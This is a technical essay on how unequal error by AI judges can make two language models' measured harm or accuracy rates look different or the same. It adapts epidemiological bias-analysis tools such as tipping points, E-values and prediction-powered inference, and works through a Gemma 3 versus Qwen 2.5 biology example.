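| 40% | 3.6% |

If the false-positive rate on B is plotted horizontally and the sensitivity on B vertically, this line is almost vertical. The false-positive rate on the line is 2.8% at the top and 4% near the bottom, where the judge does no better than chance. B is truly more harmful to the left of the line, and A is to the right. If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, its false-positive rate is 1% and its sensitivity is 85%, which is about two points to the left of the line. In the Microsoft example, where harm is common, the line slopes at 45 degrees because a one-point change in sensitivity has as much effect as a one-point change in the false-positive rate.

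Raising the judge's sensitivity on B cannot remove the gap by itself. With a false-positive rate of 1% on B, equal true harm rates would require a sensitivity of 253%. Even if the judge caught every harmful response from B, B's true harm rate would still be 3.0%, about two and a half times A's.

A difference in sensitivity can explain the gap only if the judge is also poor at detecting harm from A. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% on both models, and the sensitivity is 34% on A and 100% on B. Both models then have a true attack success rate of 3.03%, or 303 harmful responses in 10,000. The judge catches 103 of A's and all 303 of B's, and wrongly flags 97 harmless responses from each model, so it flags 200 responses from A and 400 from B. At this false-positive rate, the true rates can be equal only if the sensitivity on A is at most 34%, because the sensitivity on B cannot exceed 100%.

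The results so far assume a false-positive rate of 1% on A. The next table varies that rate and keeps the sensitivity at 85% on both models.

| False-positive rate on A | Rate on B that removes the gap | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05% | 2.05 | – |
| 0.5% | 2.54% | 2.04 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 3.02% | 2.02 | 3.0 |
| 1.5% | 3.51% | 2.01 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 4.00% | 2.00 | 2.0 |

The required difference between the judge's false-positive rates on the two systems hardly changes with the rate assumed for A, so a tester can state it without knowing that rate. If the judge is equally sensitive on both systems, the difference equals the judged gap divided by 1 − π, where π is the systems' shared true attack success rate. When harm is rare, this is close to the judged gap.

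The tipping point can be a gap other than zero. If a tester would choose A only when B is at least one percentage point more harmful, a false-positive rate of 2.2% on B is enough to change the decision.

### Errors that hide a difference

Unequal error can also make two different models look the same. Curman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem in medicine in *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*. They compared 399,615 US patients whose records showed psychological stress with an equal number of matched patients whose records did not, and found no consistent link with most of the skin diseases they studied. Some of the comparison patients may have had unrecorded stress, which would make the two groups look alike. Curman and colleagues therefore calculated how common unrecorded stress would have to be for their results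 to be compatible with a true increase in risk of 20%, 30% or 50%. They concluded that incomplete records could not explain the lack of association.

Suppose the judge flags 2% of the responses from both A and B. On A, its sensitivity is 85% and its false-positive rate is 1%, as before, so A's true harm rate is 1.19%. B's true harm rate could be twice as high if the judge had the same false-positive rate on B but a sensitivity of only 43%. A lower false-positive rate alone could not hide a doubling, because at 85% sensitivity the judge would flag enough harmful responses to put B's judged rate above 2%. When harm is rare, a judge creates a false gap mainly through false positives but hides a real one mainly by missing harm, so a claim that a new model is no worse than the old one depends more on the judge's sensitivity than on its false-positive rate.

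### A bound that needs no error rates

The tipping line requires assumptions about the judge's errors on A, but a cruder result does not. Let R be the ratio of the judged rates, p_B/p_A, which is 2 in the rare-harm example. If the two models are equally harmful, then either Se_B/Se_A or f_B/f_A must be at least R.

To prove it, suppose that both ratios were smaller than R. Then Se_B < R·Se_A and f_B < R·f_A, and so

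p_B = π·Se_B + (1 − π)·f_B < R·[π·Se_A + (1 − π)·f_A] = R·p_A = p_B

If two equally safe systems have judged attack success rates whose ratio is R, then the ratio of sensitivities or the ratio of false-positive rates must be at least R, because if both were below R, the ratio of judged rates would be too. In the Microsoft example, the ratio of judged rates is 1.30 and the ratio of sensitivities is only 1.18, but the ratio of false-positive rates is 1.88, which satisfies the bound.

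VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, derive this bound for epidemiology from a more general theorem. In the terms used here, let M be the larger of the two error ratios. If B is at least as harmful as A, then

π_B/π_A ≥ R/M

A short proof runs as follows (author's derivation). Because neither of the judge's rates on B exceeds M times its rate on A,

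p_B ≤ M·[π_B·Se_A + (1 − π_B)·f_A]

When π_B is at least π_A, the share of harmless responses, 1 − π_B, is at most (π_B/π_A)·(1 − π_A). The bracketed expression is therefore at most (π_B/π_A)·p_A, and dividing by p_A gives the result.

Suppose a tester is confident that the judge is at most 1.5 times as likely to flag a response from B as an equally harmful or equally harmless response from A. If the judged rates are 2% for A and 4% for B, B's true harm rate must be at least 2/1.5, or about 1.33, times A's. The theorem assumes that B is at least as harmful as A, which follows whenever M (here 1.5) is below R (here 2) and the judge does better than chance on A (author's derivation).

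VanderWeele and Li designed the bound for studies without validation data. In such studies, the four error rates are hard to specify, and so many combinations of them remove a result that the analysis becomes difficult to interpret. The bound is simpler, but it can only rule explanations out. For example, if a judge's false-positive rate rises from 0.1% on A to 0.3% on B, the threefold increase satisfies the bound but accounts for only about 0.2 points of a two-point gap, so the tipping line would reject that explanation.

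VanderWeele and Li's own example is a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru. Women with low social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression of those with high support. The women reported their own support when researchers assessed them for depression, so depression may have affected their answers. Because the measurement error is in the exposure, as in the resin study, VanderWeele and Li use odds ratios and add some conditions on the pattern of errors. Under those conditions, depression would have to change the odds of reporting high support by a factor of at least 1.51 to explain the whole association. They call an effect of this size moderately strong but perhaps not entirely implausible. To bring the association down to 1.1, which they treat as too small to matter, the factor would need to be 1.51/1.1, or 1.37.

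### Comparison with the E-value

Epidemiologists more often ask the same kind of question about confounders, as Cornfield did for smoking. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a summary number for this purpose, the E-value. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away the observed association. The formula, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* sets out for practitioners, is

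E = R + √(R·(R − 1))

for an observed risk ratio R above 1. A confounder that has a risk ratio of E with both can inflate an association by a factor of at most E²/(2E − 1). Setting that factor equal to R and solving for E gives the formula.

An observed ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.4, but a twofold difference in judge error could be enough to explain it. For a ratio of 1.1, VanderWeele and Li give 1.43 for the confounder and 1.1 for measurement error. The confounder has to be strongly associated with both the exposure and the outcome, whereas measurement error changes the recorded outcome directly.

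VanderWeele and Li conclude that differential error can be a more serious threat than confounding where it occurs, but that it may be less common because researchers can often use objective outcomes such as death. When two language models answer the same prompts under the same settings, the prompts cannot confound the comparison, and the outcome is a judgement about text. The judge's error is therefore the larger concern.

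### The edge of the confidence interval

The calculations so far find how much error would remove the estimated gap. Much less error can be enough for a result to lose its statistical support. In the Peruvian study, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.03 to 2.22, so differential error of only 1.03 would extend the interval to include no association. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) recommends reporting the E-value for both the estimate and the confidence limit closest to no association. Tipping points are also worth reporting for both.

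The next table applies it to judged rates of 2% and 4%, assuming 85% sensitivity on both models, a 1% false-positive rate on A, and independence between the two sets of responses.

| Prompts per model | 95% interval for the ratio of judged rates | False-positive rate on B at which the interval for the corrected gap reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.18–3.40 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.69–2.36 | 2.5% |
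| Unlimited | 2.00 | 3.0% |

With 1,000 prompts, the result loses significance if the judge's false-positive rate is only half a percentage point higher on B. More prompts raise this tipping point, but never above 3.0%, where the estimated gap is zero. Strengthening the comparison further requires learning more about the judge.

Ruling out a small tipping point also takes a lot of labelled data. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 1.5% from one of 1% takes about 7,750 labelled harmless responses per model, ten times as many as distinguishing 3% from 1% (author's calculation).

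In clinical trials, "tipping point" usually refers to missing outcomes. When patients drop out, the analyst assumes worse and worse results for the missing patients on the new treatment until the benefit is no longer statistically significant, then considers whether results that bad are believable. A judge can also leave outcomes missing, for instance by returning no usable label. Suppose the judge flags 200 of A's 10,000 responses and 400 of B's 10,000, but returns no label for 300 of A's. If 200 of those 300 would have counted as harmful, the gap disappears.

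### Whether the tipping point is plausible

A tipping point measures how much error would be needed to explain the observed difference, not how much error there is. The E-value depends only on the observed ratio, and the minimum error ratio in VanderWeele and Li's bound equals the observed ratio. If two comparisons each have judged rates of 2% and 4%, they have the same bound, even if one used a carefully validated judge and the other used a list of forbidden words.

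Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) warn in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* that calculating E-values automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. Other biases may also undermine a result with a large E-value. They recommend using existing sensitivity analyses with careful assumptions and systematically assessing how common and how strong the known confounders are.

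The same three researchers then examined how the E-value was used in practice. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) collected 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Few of the papers concluded that confounding threatened their results. The E-values in those few overlapped in size with those in the other papers, so the size of the E-value seems to have had little influence on the conclusion.

VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding (2019) replied to the first criticism in the same journal issue with *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value*. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) replied to the second in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*. They agree that researchers have misused the measure and that it is "not context-free". They have never set a cut-off for a large or small E-value, because the right comparison depends on the exposure, the outcome and the confounders measured.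 They blame much of the trouble on reporting. Only 34 of the 87 papers named a specific confounder that the study had missed, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence limit. They suspect that researchers report E-values mainly when the values are large.

Yet of 69 comparison papers that appeared in the same journals but did not use E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. VanderWeele and Mathur argue that some formal assessment is better than none, and would welcome it if the debate led researchers to use fuller methods.

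Both sides therefore agree that the number needs outside evidence, but they disagree on whether publishing it encourages people to look for that evidence. For a judge's errors, the critics' worry seems justified if a tester reports only that "the judge would have to be twice as likely to flag B". When false-positive rates are low, a twofold difference may be only one or two responses in a hundred. The false-positive rate of Crayton's scorer varied by far more than that across prompt wordings, although the samples were small.

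Following VanderWeele and Mathur's advice, a tester should name the feature of B's responses that might mislead the judge, such as repeating a request before refusing it, and compare the tipping point with error rates that others have measured for the same judge. The tester can also use the tipping line to decide which responses to check. Suppose each model gave 10,000 responses in the rare-harm example. If the judge flags 85% of B's harmful responses and 1% of its harmless ones, the same rates as for A, about 304 of B's 400 flagged responses are truly harmful. If it instead flags 3.0% of B's harmless responses, only about 101 are. An expert who labels 40 of B's flagged responses at random would expect to find about 30 harmful ones in the first case and 10 in the second.

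The expert could not use those labels to test the other explanation, in which the judge catches only 34% of A's harmful responses. That requires labeling responses from A that the judge did not flag. Among 1,000 of them, about 20 would be harmful if the sensitivity were 34%, and about 2 if it were 85%.

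## A comparison that the judge reversed: Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions

Testers can calculate how much a judge's error rates would have to differ between two models to explain a gap in their scores. They seldom learn how much the rates did differ, because few comparisons have a correct label for every response. For multiple-choice questions, the answer key provides these labels. Fiedler used such questions to compare two language models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was more accurate on biology questions, but two AI judges put Qwen 2.5 well ahead.

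The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. Each model wrote out its reasoning and chose a letter. Fiedler deleted the letter and asked two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. Gemma 4 31B is a newer model from the same family as Gemma 3. The judges did not see the answer key, so they had to solve each question themselves. Fiedler randomly picked 239 of the 717 biology questions to measure the judges' errors and compared the models on the other 478.

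The outcome here is accuracy, not harm, so a higher rate is better. Sensitivity (Se) becomes the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and the false-positive rate (f) the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If θ is the share of a model's answers that are right according to the key, its judged accuracy is

p = Se·θ + f·(1 − θ)

This is the same equation as for harm, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the Rogan-Gladen correction from it in this form. The weights are very different because about three-quarters of the answers are right. Unlike in the rare-harm examples, a difference in sensitivity matters about three times as much as an equal difference in the false-positive rate.

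| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judged by Mistral Large | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Judged by Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% | 78.2% | −11.5 |

The 95% intervals for the judged gaps, −17.3 to −7.9 and −16.5 to −6.3, are far from the true gap. Mistral Large rated Gemma 3 6.7 points too low and Qwen 2.5 10.8 points too high. Gemma 4 made the same kind of error, so a tester who used it to check Mistral Large would have been falsely reassured. Gemma 4's error also disfavoured its own model family, whereas researchers usually worry that judges will favour theirs.

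### Errors on each model

Fiedler measured each judge's error rates separately on the two models, using the labelled third of the questions.

| Judge | Model | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 74.6% | 65.2% | 0.094 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 98.8% | 60.5% | 0.382 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 | 74.6% | 56.5% | 0.181 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 | 97.5% | 44.7% | 0.528 |

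Both judges accepted nearly every right answer from Qwen 2.5 but rejected a quarter of those from Gemma 3. They accepted roughly half or more of the wrong answers. On Gemma 3, Mistral Large accepted right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones, so its verdicts gave very little information about accuracy. The 95% intervals for the difference in J between the models exclude zero for both judges (−0.456 to −0.125 for Mistral Large, −0.505 to −0.190 for Gemma 4).

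Fiedler does not explain why the judges were harder on Gemma 3. One reason may be that a model can reach the right letter by faulty reasoning, which the answer key marks correct but Fiedler instructs the judge to reject. If Gemma 3 did this more often than Qwen 2.5, the judge's measured sensitivity would be lower for Gemma 3 even if the judge assessed the reasoning well.

### Whether the errors exceed the tipping point

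If both models have the same true accuracy, θ, then by the tipping-line argument the judged gap in Qwen 2.5's favour is θ times the difference in sensitivity plus (1 − θ) times the difference in the false-positive rate. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 24.2 points higher on Qwen 2.5, partly offset by a false-positive rate that was 4.7 points lower. For Gemma 4, the differences were 22.9 and 11.8 points. The table shows the false gap that these errors would produce (author's calculation).

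| True accuracy of both models | False gap, Mistral Large | False gap, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| 70% | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 18.4 | 16.0 |
| Judged gap to explain | 12.7 | 11.5 |

The measured errors could account for the whole judged gap if the two models' shared accuracy is at least about 60% with Mistral Large as the judge, or 67% with Gemma 4. The labelled questions show that their accuracy was probably that high. Fiedler's error rates imply that Gemma 3 answered 193 of the 239 questions correctly (81%) and Qwen 2.5 answered 163 (68%) (author's calculation). A bias analysis would therefore have given the tester reason to drop the claim that Qwen 2.5 is better.

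It would not have proved that Gemma 3 is better. The interval for Mistral Large's difference in sensitivity runs from 17.9 to 30.7 points. At the lower end, if both models were 75% accurate, the judge's errors would produce a false gap of 12.3 points, just short of the observed 12.7.

The result also depends on how the tester estimates θ. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to Mistral Large's labels gives Qwen 2.5 an accuracy of 57.7%, which is far too low because the formula magnifies sampling noise. At that accuracy, the judge's errors would explain only 12.0 of the 12.7 points. Mistral Large accepted 86.6% of Qwen 2.5's answers on the labelled questions and 82.6% on the rest. Dividing that four-point difference by a J of 0.382 gives 10.5 points, which is how far the estimate falls below the 68.2% that Qwen 2.5 scored on the labelled questions.

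### Correcting with shared or separate error rates

If Lee and colleagues' assumption holds, a tester can reuse a judge's error rates on a new model. Fiedler tried this by treating Qwen 2.5 as an established model with labels and Gemma 3 as a new model without them. Applying Qwen 2.5's error rates to both models made the gap much worse. With Mistral Large as the judge, it went from −12.7 to −33.0 points (interval −49.3 to −19.4). With Gemma 4 as the judge, it went from −11.5 to −21.8.

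The shared correction assumes that Mistral Large accepts 98.8% of Gemma 3's right answers. Since the judge accepted only 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers overall, and would have accepted 60.5% even if every answer had been wrong, the formula concludes that few were right. It puts Gemma 3's accuracy at 24.4%, when the true figure was 76.6%. For a large labelled set, Fiedler derives the resulting error in the newcomer's accuracy, which in the notation used here is

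[θ_G·(Se_G − Se_Q) + (1 − θ_G)·(f_G − f_Q)] / J_Q

where G stands for Gemma 3 and Q for Qwen 2.5. The numerator is the same weighted sum of error differences that determines the tipping point, and dividing by J then enlarges it. For Mistral Large the expression gives −46 points (author's calculation), most of the actual error of −52. Switching to another estimator does not help, because Fiedler shows that any method that recovers the true gap from judge labels with shared error rates has to divide by J.

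Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes the false assumption but leaves a very small denominator for Gemma 3, and the intervals for the corrected gap are wide enough to allow almost any result. For Mistral Large, the gap had a median of −0.2 points and an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. For Gemma 4, the median was −6.6 and the interval ran from −64.1 to +34.6.

The cause is that the labelled set contained only 46 of Gemma 3's wrong answers, so the 95% interval for Mistral Large's false-positive rate runs from 51% to 79%. The formula gives Gemma 3 an accuracy of 68% if that rate is 60%, but 16% if it is 69% (author's calculation).

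Fiedler computed the intervals by resampling the labelled and unlabelled questions 10,000 times and repeating the correction each time. This is close to a probabilistic bias analysis whose priors come only from the validation labels, so such an analysis would have been just as imprecise. It would also have left out evidence, because the Rogan-Gladen formula uses the labelled questions only to estimate error rates. Those questions were a random sample, so the 81% that Gemma 3 got right is also evidence of its overall accuracy.

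### A false gap in mathematics

The comparison on mathematics questions looked much less vulnerable to judge error. The models were almost equally accurate (73.8% for Gemma 3 and 73.5% for Qwen 2.5), and both judges performed better than in biology. For Mistral Large, J was 0.397 on Gemma 3 and 0.516 on Qwen 2.5, and the interval for the difference, −0.253 to 0.016, includes zero. For Gemma 4, J was 0.642 on Gemma 3 and 0.671 on Qwen 2.5. Qwen 2.5 nonetheless had a significant lead under both judges, of 4.6 points with Mistral Large and 3.8 with Gemma 4, and the shared correction increased these leads to 8.9 and 5.7 points.

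Fiedler recommends checking the difference in J before sharing error rates between models, and warns that an interval for the difference that includes zero is necessary but not sufficient to justify sharing them. This is partly because J is the wrong summary for this purpose, as Microsoft's example of two equally safe systems with the same J showed.

In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 88.7% on Gemma 3 and 94.7% on Qwen 2.5. The interval for this difference, 2.1 to 9.9 points, excludes zero. Given the measured false-positive rates and a shared accuracy of 74%, a sensitivity difference of 8.3 points would remove the judged gap (author's calculation). Because 8.3 points is inside the interval, a tester reassured by the difference in J would have learned from the tipping point that judge error could explain the gap.

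Most answers were wrong in two other subjects, engineering and law. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's false-positive rate was 36.3% for Gemma 3 and 20.4% for Qwen 2.5, and the judged gap between the models was 9.3 points when the true gap was 1.2. The false-positive rate was the main cause of this error because only about 39% of answers were right, and it would be the main cause in a safety test too. On law questions, the same judge scored Gemma 3 at 72.3% and Qwen 2.5 at 69.8%, when the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. The judged gap of 2.5 points was almost exactly right only because the judge overrated both models by about 39 points.

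### Labelling responses from both models

This suggests an objection to bias analysis, which is that testers should label some responses from each model instead of speculating about the judge's errors. Testers often use a small set of labels only to show that the judge agrees with people, which is not enough. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that a judge whose yes-or-no labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which is conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement, could still lead tests to show a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time.

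Prediction-powered inference uses the labels to correct the estimate directly. The judge labels every response, and experts label a random sample of them. For one model, the estimate is

θ̂ = ȳ + λ·(p_rest − p_sample)

where ȳ is the model's accuracy on the sample according to the experts, p_sample is its judged accuracy on the same sample, and p_rest is its judged accuracy on the remaining responses. The weight λ controls how much the judge counts. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the expert labels. If it is 1, the judge's rate replaces the experts' rate, after subtracting the judge's average error on the sample.

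*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the formula to differences between two models that answered the same prompts. For each prompt, the expert score for one model is subtracted from the expert score for the other, and the same is done with the judge's scores. The estimate of the gap is unbiased for any fixed λ, however strongly the judge's errors favor one model. Because experts label a random sample, the judge's average difference has the same expected value in the sample and in the remaining prompts, so its errors cancel on average. The method doesn't require estimating sensitivity or dividing by J.

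The judge's quality determines only how many labels the method saves. With a good choice of λ and many unlabelled responses, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the expert and judged differences. If that correlation is zero, λ is zero and the tester relies on the expert labels alone. Arawjo advises at least 30 random labels per model, never fewer than 15, and a squared correlation of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing. Testers must not adjust the judge's prompt on responses that they later use for the correction, because the judge's errors would then look smaller than they are.

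The judges did poorly on the biology questions. The squared correlation between Mistral Large's labels and the answer key was about 0.007 for Gemma 3 and 0.27 for Qwen 2.5. By Arawjo's formula for effective sample size, having the judge label the whole set added about as much information as one more labelled answer from Gemma 3 and 53 more from Qwen 2.5, on top of the 239 for each model (author's calculation).

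Fiedler's prediction-powered estimates of the gap were +14.9 points with Mistral Large and +13.7 with Gemma 4 using half the labelled questions for each model, and +14.2 and +13.3 using all of them. These estimates have the right sign, unlike the raw and shared-correction results, but they are about three times the true gap of 4.8 points, and three of the four intervals lie entirely above it.

The choice of labelled questions seems to explain this. Gemma 3 led by 12.6 points on those 239 questions, a random third of the set, but by 4.8 points on the other 478 and 7.4 over all 717 (author's calculation). The judges were too weak to correct this imbalance. With Mistral Large, λ for Gemma 3 was only about 0.05, so its estimate moved only from 80.8% to 80.6%. The method is unbiased over many random samples, but the estimate from a tester's single sample can still be off. In mathematics, law and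 engineering, all 12 of Fiedler's prediction-powered intervals contained the true gap.

### When bias analysis is still needed

Testers who can label a random sample from both models should usually do that first. In the rare-harm example, the judged rates are 2% and 4%. If the judge's sensitivity is 85% and its false-positive rate is 1% on both models, the true rates are about 1.2% and 3.6%. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability takes about 640 expert labels per model without the judge, or about 270 per model with prediction-powered inference and a very large judged set (author's calculation).

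Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the tested model succeeds, no unbiased method can cut the number of required labels by more than half. For example, this limit applies if a model responds safely to 98% of prompts and the judge agrees with experts on 95% of the responses. Testers will face the limit more often as models become safer.

Thirty labels per model, the minimum that Arawjo recommends, may be too few to detect rare harm. If 1.2% of a model's responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 70% chance of including none. The usual formula then sets λ to zero and estimates a harm rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty (author's calculation). Arawjo describes a similar problem when the judge and the experts agree on every label, and suggests adding two invented items per model, one with each type of judge error. With so few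 labels, a tipping point better reflects what the tester knows.

Bias analysis is also needed when the labels are not a random sample. Testers often send experts only the responses that the judge flagged, so the judge's sensitivity is unknown. Readers of a published comparison must rely on bias analysis because they usually cannot obtain the responses and have them labelled.

Prediction-powered inference also treats the expert labels as the truth. That is reasonable for an answer key, but experts can disagree about harm. If they are stricter with one model's style than with another's, the corrected result will include their bias. A bias analysis can assign error rates to the experts as well as to the judge.

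### Likelihood estimation with bounded judge errors

Information about the judge from outside the labelled sample can be useful. Feng and colleagues compared tests of one model's failure rate using 100 expert labels and 10,000 judge labels. Every practical method, including prediction-powered inference, had less power than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to recover some of that loss by assuming limits on how bad the judge can be. Their method estimates the true harm rate π, the judge's sensitivity Se and its false-positive rate f together. A labelled response is harmful and flagged with probability π·Se, harmful and missed with probability π·(1 − Se), harmless and flagged with probability (1 − π)·f, and harmless and unflagged with probability (1 − π)·(1 − f). An unlabelled response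 is flagged with probability p = π·Se + (1 − π)·f. The method finds the values of π, Se and f that make the observed labels most probable, while keeping Se and f within set bounds.

By default, the bounds come from the labelled responses. Shen and colleagues start with a uniform prior for each error rate, update it with the labels, and keep the middle 75% of the resulting distribution, so the bounds tighten as labels accumulate. In one test, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

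If the bounds exclude the judge's real error rates, the estimate is biased, and adding responses does not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that, for small mistakes in fixed error rates, a mistake in f matters (1 − π)/π times as much as an equal mistake in Se. These are the same weights as in the tipping line, so testers with a limited budget should spend it on estimating the false-positive rate.

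Like a bias analysis, the method uses bounds as a simple prior, but it handles one model at a time and returns a best estimate rather than showing which assumptions would change the conclusion. For Gemma 3 in biology, the method's default bounds would have been roughly 71% to 78% for Mistral Large's sensitivity and 57% to 72% for its false-positive rate (author's calculation). Because those ranges overlap, they would not have established that the judge did better than chance. Bounds based on Qwen 2.5's labels would have been much tighter, but they would have put sensitivity above 96%, excluding the 75% that the judge achieved on Gemma 3. Anyone who borrows bounds from another model has to widen them according to how far they think the judge's error rates could differ between the two models.

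## Choosing priors for unequal error: a US health survey and a vaccination study

A tester who takes a judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another has to decide how much the rates could differ between the two. Epidemiologists face the same decision with cases and controls, and a wrong choice can leave the corrected result further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014) showed this in *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, using data that included both the true exposure and the recorded one.

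### Simulated records with known errors

Johnson and colleagues simulated 10,000 people, 10% of whom had a disease (the cases). In one dataset, 10% of both cases and non-cases were exposed, so the true odds ratio was 1. They then added errors to the exposure records. In one version, sensitivity and specificity were 90% for everyone. In another, both rates were five percentage points higher among cases than among non-cases, and in a third they were five points lower.

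They corrected each version by probabilistic bias analysis, with 10,000 draws for each assumption about the error. Each prior was triangular, peaking at one value and falling steadily to zero five points above and below it. They kept the peaks as close as they could to the actual error rates, so that the priors were wrong mainly about how the error differed between the groups. The true odds ratio is 1, so any median in the table other than 1 is biased.

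| Actual accuracy of the cases' records | Uncorrected odds ratio | Assuming equal accuracy | Assuming cases' records more accurate | Assuming cases' records less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the others' | 1.00 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 1.54 (0.89–3.16) | 0.43 (0.03–1.22) |
| Higher | 0.75 | 0.56 (0.19–0.69) | 1.01 (0.49–2.14) | 0.18 (0.02–0.65) |
| Lower | 1.42 | 1.95 (1.67–2.77) | 2.46 (1.53–4.94) | 1.01 (0.40–2.23) |

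Every analysis with a wrong assumption gave an odds ratio further from 1 than the uncorrected records did. When the cases' records were more accurate, assuming equal error changed the estimate from 0.75 to 0.56, and assuming they were less accurate changed it to 0.18. In four of the six analyses with wrong assumptions, the 95% simulation interval did not include the true value.

Five points matter this much because exposure was rare, as harm often is. The true exposure rate among cases was 10%, so five more false positives per hundred unexposed cases raise the measured rate by 4.5 points.

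Johnson and colleagues also tried a compromise, giving the cases and the others the same prior but drawing their error rates independently. When the error was equal, this widened the interval from 1.00–1.00 to 0.46–2.19. When it was unequal, the medians were as wrong as before (0.56 and 1.97), and one of the two intervals still excluded the true value. Independent draws make the result less certain without moving its centre, because the two groups' error rates are still equal on average.

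In a further dataset, every record had the same 90% chance of being right, but by chance more mistakes fell on one side, and the recorded odds ratio was 1.14. Correcting for equal error gave 1.30, with an interval from 1.21 to 1.58. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) explain that equal error describes probabilities, so its effect in any one study is partly unpredictable. In a dataset of this size, an odds ratio of 1.14 is about 1.6 standard errors from 1 (author's calculation), which is ordinary sampling noise. The interval missed the true value because it allowed only for uncertainty in the error rates. The remedy is to add sampling error to each draw, as in the resin analysis, rather than to widen the priors.

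### Obesity and diabetes in a US health survey

Johnson and colleagues next used real data on 8,123 women from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The women reported their height and weight in an interview, and survey staff measured both a week or two later. The odds ratio between obesity and diabetes was 6.06 with the measured values and 5.53 with the reported ones.

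Johnson and colleagues pretended that they had only the women's reports. They searched the literature and found five studies of how accurately US women report obesity. Most put the sensitivity near 90%, so the prior for sensitivity peaked there, with limits of 85% and 95%. The prior for specificity peaked at 97%, with limits of 94% and 100%. None of the studies gave separate figures for women with diabetes.

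All the corrections overshot, with medians from 6.39 to 9.37. The closest (6.39, interval 5.24 to 7.96) came from assuming that women with diabetes report more accurately. That was true of sensitivity, which was 92% for women with diabetes and 83% for women without, but not of specificity, which was 97% and 98%.

The sensitivity for women without diabetes was therefore below the lowest value the prior allowed. Fixing sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 97% in both groups gives an odds ratio of 7.5. Using each group's actual sensitivity and keeping specificity at 97% lowers it to 6.2 (author's calculation), so nearly all of the error came from assuming equal sensitivity. The choice among the five studies mattered less. Under the best assumption, using each study's figures alone gave medians between 6.15 and 7.11, and every interval contained 6.06.

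None of the intervals included an odds ratio of 1, so Johnson and colleagues could still conclude with some confidence that misreporting did not account for the association. They point out that they tried only a few patterns of error, and none in which one group had higher sensitivity and the other had higher specificity. The survey's actual errors had a slight version of that pattern. It is also a likely pattern for an AI judge, because a judge that is stricter with one model catches more of that model's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of its harmless ones. In Microsoft's example, both rates were 14 points higher on one system.

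### Influenza testing at two sites

The vaccination study, *Estimating community-wide indirect effects of influenza vaccination* (Arinaminpathy, Reed and colleagues, 2024), examined whether a programme offering free influenza vaccines in elementary schools in Oakland, California, also protected older people, who might catch influenza from children. Comparing the change in hospital admissions with confirmed influenza among people aged 65 and over in Oakland to the change in a neighbouring school district gave an estimated reduction of 22.3% (interval 7.6% to 37.1%). A mathematical model of how influenza spreads gave an estimate of 2.1%.

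One possible explanation is that hospitals in the Oakland area tested fewer of their patients. Untested patients with influenza are missing from the count, so the testing rate acts as the count's sensitivity. To correct the count, Arinaminpathy and colleagues divided the number of confirmed cases by the testing rate. They had data on testing rates in the region but could not split them by site, much as a tester with validation labels pooled across models cannot split them by model. They gave both sites the same prior for the testing rate, a Beta(44, 32) distribution with a mean of 58%.

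The correction changed the estimated effect from 160 fewer admissions per 100,000 people to 277 fewer, which is almost exactly 160 divided by 0.58. The corrected relative reduction was 28.6%, with an interval of 27.5% to 29.9%. Independent draws for the two sites would have made that interval far wider, so the sites must have shared a testing rate in each draw (author's inference). The analysis therefore assumed equal error and could not have detected unequal error.

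Arinaminpathy and colleagues then corrected the counts with every combination of testing rates for the two sites, in steps of one percentage point. Only 1.4% of the combinations made the estimate consistent with the mathematical model. In those combinations, the testing rate was about 15 to 23 percentage points lower at hospitals near Oakland than at hospitals near the comparison schools.

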